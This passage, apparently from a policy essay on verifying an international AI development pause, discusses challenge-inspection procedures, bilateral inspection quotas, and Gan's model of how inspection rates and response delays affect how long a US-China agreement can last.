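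Hidden sites are harder because of false alarms. Some of the methods listed by Koopmanschap and Barten also require airspace access and help from utilities, which a cheating state could withhold. Staff could use judgement where an automatic alarm can't, but the IAEA's hesitation after North Korea's refusal suggests that staff may become as cautious as governments.

**Steps from questions to entry** would have a state ask about a building, then ask for a visit, and only then demand an inspection. This makes the first move easier and lets its rival give way early without admitting guilt. The danger is that an accused government will insist on finishing every step, and it can empty a server room in the meantime. Fixed deadlines would reduce this risk if the case moved to the next step automatically whenever an answer was late or didn't satisfy the requesting state. The host should also have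 to preserve its logs and allow monitoring of the exits from the moment the first question arrives. With those conditions, this looks like the most promising option, because it lowers the political risk that seems to have kept the chemical treaty's procedure unused. The last step would still need a rule, and a red light would fit best.

### When only two powers sign

If the United States and China made an agreement alone, there would be no neutral council to judge inspection requests, so either the accused country could veto an inspection or no one could block it. Adding neutral governments would help only if both powers agreed to be outvoted, which seems unlikely because both regard AI as vital.

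Past treaties between two powers mostly avoided the question by letting each side inspect the other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. For 13 years, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched the trucks leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Scher and colleagues note that the first START treaty led to hundreds of inspections within a few years. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, its successor, New START, provided for 18 a year.

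A quota is the obvious choice here too, and each side could use its own intelligence to choose where to inspect. But those treaties covered listed sites, so an AI agreement would also need to give each power the right to name any building for inspection.

Gan's 32 percent gives a rough idea of how large such a quota should be. Suppose American intelligence has a list of suspicious buildings, one of which is a secret data centre that inspectors would recognise if they visited. If they inspected 18 buildings a year, chosen at random from the list, it could contain up to 56 buildings before the chance of finding the data centre that year fell below 32 percent. Narrowing the list that far would be hard but may be possible.

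Inspectors would have less time if the cheating started later in the pause. In Gan's model, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so if the weaker one starts cheating after two years, it would need only 5.74 months. Only eight of the 18 inspections would fit into that time, and the list could then have no more than 25 buildings. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the leader from the start, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

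Slow procedures shorten an agreement for the same reason. In Gan's main example, the agreement can last until month 18.9, after which adequate monitoring costs more than either country gains from co-operating. If a country takes one month to respond to a discovery, the agreement can last only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9, a loss of about four months for each month of delay. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the security risk of letting a rival look around, so real governments might abandon an agreement sooner.

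Responding to a discovery is simpler between two powers. In the model, a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own AI development without needing anyone's permission, because a race is worth 1 to it and waiting only 0.6. But Gan assumes that the discovery is correct. A real government might misread a satellite picture and restart a race against a rival that was complying, so an innocent state would have a strong interest in letting inspectors in.

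The agreement could build on this by setting the consequence of refusal in advance. If one side kept inspectors out for more than 24 hours, the other could suspend a matching part of its own restraint until they got in. A government looking for an excuse to leave might abuse this by demanding entry to a nuclear command post, knowing it would be refused. To prevent that, the agreement could let the host offer a substitute, such as a visit by technical staff from a third country. They could tell both governments whether the building was full of AI chips, but would have no power to rule on the dispute.
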